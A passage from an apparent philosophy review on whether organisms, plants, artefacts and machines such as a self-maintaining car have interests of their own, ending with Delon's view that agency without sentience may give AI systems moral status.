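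That is a fair defence against the charge of circularity, but it limits what the argument can achieve. A critic who doubts that trees have interests can say that roots have only causal roles, or selected effects. Moosavi accepts that the argument can't independently establish which things have interests, and aims only to clarify what people who already ascribe functions are committed to.

### Whether artefacts have interests

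John Basl and Ronald Sandler accept that functions give interests to artefacts as well as organisms. As Moosavi explains, Basl holds that selection gives an organism ends, and that whatever promotes those ends is good for it. Designers also select the parts of a chef's knife for what they do. If selection is enough to give something ends, blunting the knife is bad for the knife as well as for the cook. Basl and Sandler accept this conclusion, though most philosophers would treat it as a reason to reject the theory.

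Their opponents usually say that the knife's ends are really ours. Basl and Sandler reply with the example of a sheep bred for its wool. The sheep exists for our use, but breaking its legs would still be bad for it. They also point out that parents' intentions can help explain what ends a person has, but those ends are still the person's own.

Moosavi argues that this mixes up what caused a thing to have an end with what makes it an end. A car carries people, makes noise and pollutes the air. Carrying people is its function only because that is useful to us. If a car popped into existence in a world without people, it would have no function. Wool has the function of making cloth only because of us, but a sheep's heart would still serve the sheep if we all disappeared.

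This reply depends on Moosavi's view that functions require a beneficiary, which Basl and Sandler needn't accept. Another of Moosavi's objections doesn't depend on that view. The thing that has an end is often not the thing that benefits from it. Eyes are for seeing, but seeing benefits the person, not the eyes. The purpose of an exercise routine is to make someone fitter, but nothing is good for the routine. Basl and Sandler therefore can't infer that a knife has interests just from its having an end.

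Basl tries to make the conclusion easier to accept by denying that the interests of artefacts matter morally. He imagines the last woman on Earth destroying her remaining machines before she dies, and thinks she does nothing wrong. Moosavi points out that we would expect this if the machines had no interests at all.

Bruckner looks for a criterion that includes plants and excludes knives and engines. He proposes that a thing has a good of its own if it sustains and renews itself in ways that adapt to its surroundings. An engine doesn't change its own oil, but bean plants grow thicker stems in windy places, and a Venus flytrap avoids wasting energy on false alarms by closing only if an insect trips two triggers within 20 seconds. Bruckner thinks that such responses determine what matters to the plant. This view needs some restriction, because *C. elegans* worms approach harmful bacteria, and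 infection isn't good for them. Bruckner could count only responses that help to sustain the organism, but then he, like defenders of the organisational account, would have to explain why survival should count as good for a plant.

Bruckner's criterion also applies to machines. He imagines Tessler, a self-driving car that charges itself, changes its own brake fluid and drives to a garage when it needs a new part. If all the people died, he says, driving off a cliff would still be bad for Tessler. Mossio and Bich would probably disagree, because Tessler maintains its parts but doesn't produce them. Bruckner adds that any moral reasons to protect such a car would be extremely weak, since it isn't conscious.

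Delon, in *Agential value*, gives such interests more importance. He argues that agency is enough for moral status even without sentience, and he has AI systems in mind. If he is right, whether a trained system pursues goals of its own affects how people may treat it, not just how well they can predict it. The definition of an agent then matters a great deal. Butlin's minimal sense would include a simple Q-learning program, whereas Sehon would exclude it.
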